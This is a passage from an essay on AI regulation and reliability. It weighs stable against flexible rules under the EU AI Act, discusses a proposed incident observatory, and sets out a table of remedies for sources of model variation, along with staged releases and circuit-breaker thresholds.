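The criteria measure how a law is written, so a law could meet all fourteen and still set bad rules. Schrepel doesn't compare the results of flexible laws with those of rigid ones. He also writes, wrongly, that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act's list but not remove them. Article 7(3) lets it remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. He expects full legislative revisions to take years, yet the 2026 amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

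That amendment also illustrates the case for stable rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited gained at least a year. If companies expect rules to change, it makes sense for them to wait. Frequent revision also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers to keep track of the changes.

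Regulators who act on guesses may also fix the wrong thing. An engineer writing as prof serious (2026) warns in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that restrictions can prevent the experiments needed to find out whether a danger is real, so a rule justified by uncertainty can keep that uncertainty from being resolved. Engineers may build a restriction so deeply into their systems that its effects outlast the law. The essay proposes an observatory that would collect data on how people use AI and reports of incidents and near misses, then pass its findings to bodies that can intervene quickly.

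This would work well for harm that starts small and can be reversed, but badly for harm that is catastrophic the first time or spreads faster than officials can respond. The proposal also still needs assessment in advance, since prof serious wants evidence from testing to allow action before anyone is harmed. An observatory also needs to know the normal failure rate before it can notice a rise.

Stable and flexible rules can work together if they govern different things. A law can set a lasting limit on how often a system may wrongly reject job applicants, while regulators update the tests used to measure that rate. Companies would then know what they have to achieve, even if they don't know exactly how regulators will check it in five years.

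### Which remedy fits which kind of sensitivity

A remedy for one kind of sensitivity often does nothing about another. Reproducible inference, for example, makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but that answer can still be wrong, and it can still change when someone adds a space to the prompt.

| Source of variation | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Train several copies and compare or average them | Strong for small models. Averaging 20 image networks cut disagreement from 10.7% to 2.0% |
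| Wording of the prompt | Test with paraphrases and score the meaning | Strong for finding the problem, but testing doesn't cure it |
| Rounding errors | Reproducible inference | Strong. All 1,000 repeated answers became identical |
| Inputs found by search | Adversarial training and simulated attacks | Partial. The best defended CIFAR-10 network still failed on a quarter of attacked pictures |
| Updates | Fixed versions and staged releases | Sound reasoning, but little direct measurement |
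| Feedback from users or decisions | Correct the data for the system's own influence | Mostly simulations |
| Spreading failures | Partitions and circuit breakers | Experience from other fields, with little testing on AI |

Fixing a model's version stops it from changing without its users' knowledge. A hospital can keep using the version it has tested until it has tested the next one. But the hospital goes without improvements in the meantime, and the data the model receives can still change. Agents that store notes can also behave differently from month to month, even if their weights stay the same.

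In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and an update makes one in 10,000 fail. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. A release to 1% of users would cause about ten, which is enough to reveal the problem if someone recognises and reports them. Slower effects, such as a recommender gradually narrowing what people watch, could easily go unnoticed at this stage.

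A strict reading of the EU's AI Act could also discourage staged releases, one of the more useful precautions. In these, developers commonly send a random share of users to a new version and compare the results. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while general-purpose models and lower-risk systems seem to have none.

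Circuit breakers need a threshold, and choosing one requires the advance measurement that Sanyal and colleagues distrust. Suppose a bank's fraud detector normally gets 1% of its decisions wrong and staff check 1,000 decisions an hour, so they typically find about ten errors. If the detector shuts down at 20 errors, it will have a false alarm about once every 300 hours. If the error rate rises to 3%, the next hour's check has a 98% chance of stopping the system. A threshold of 12 would catch smaller problems but cause false alarms several times a day. With either threshold, staff must be able to tell within the hour which decisions were wrong.
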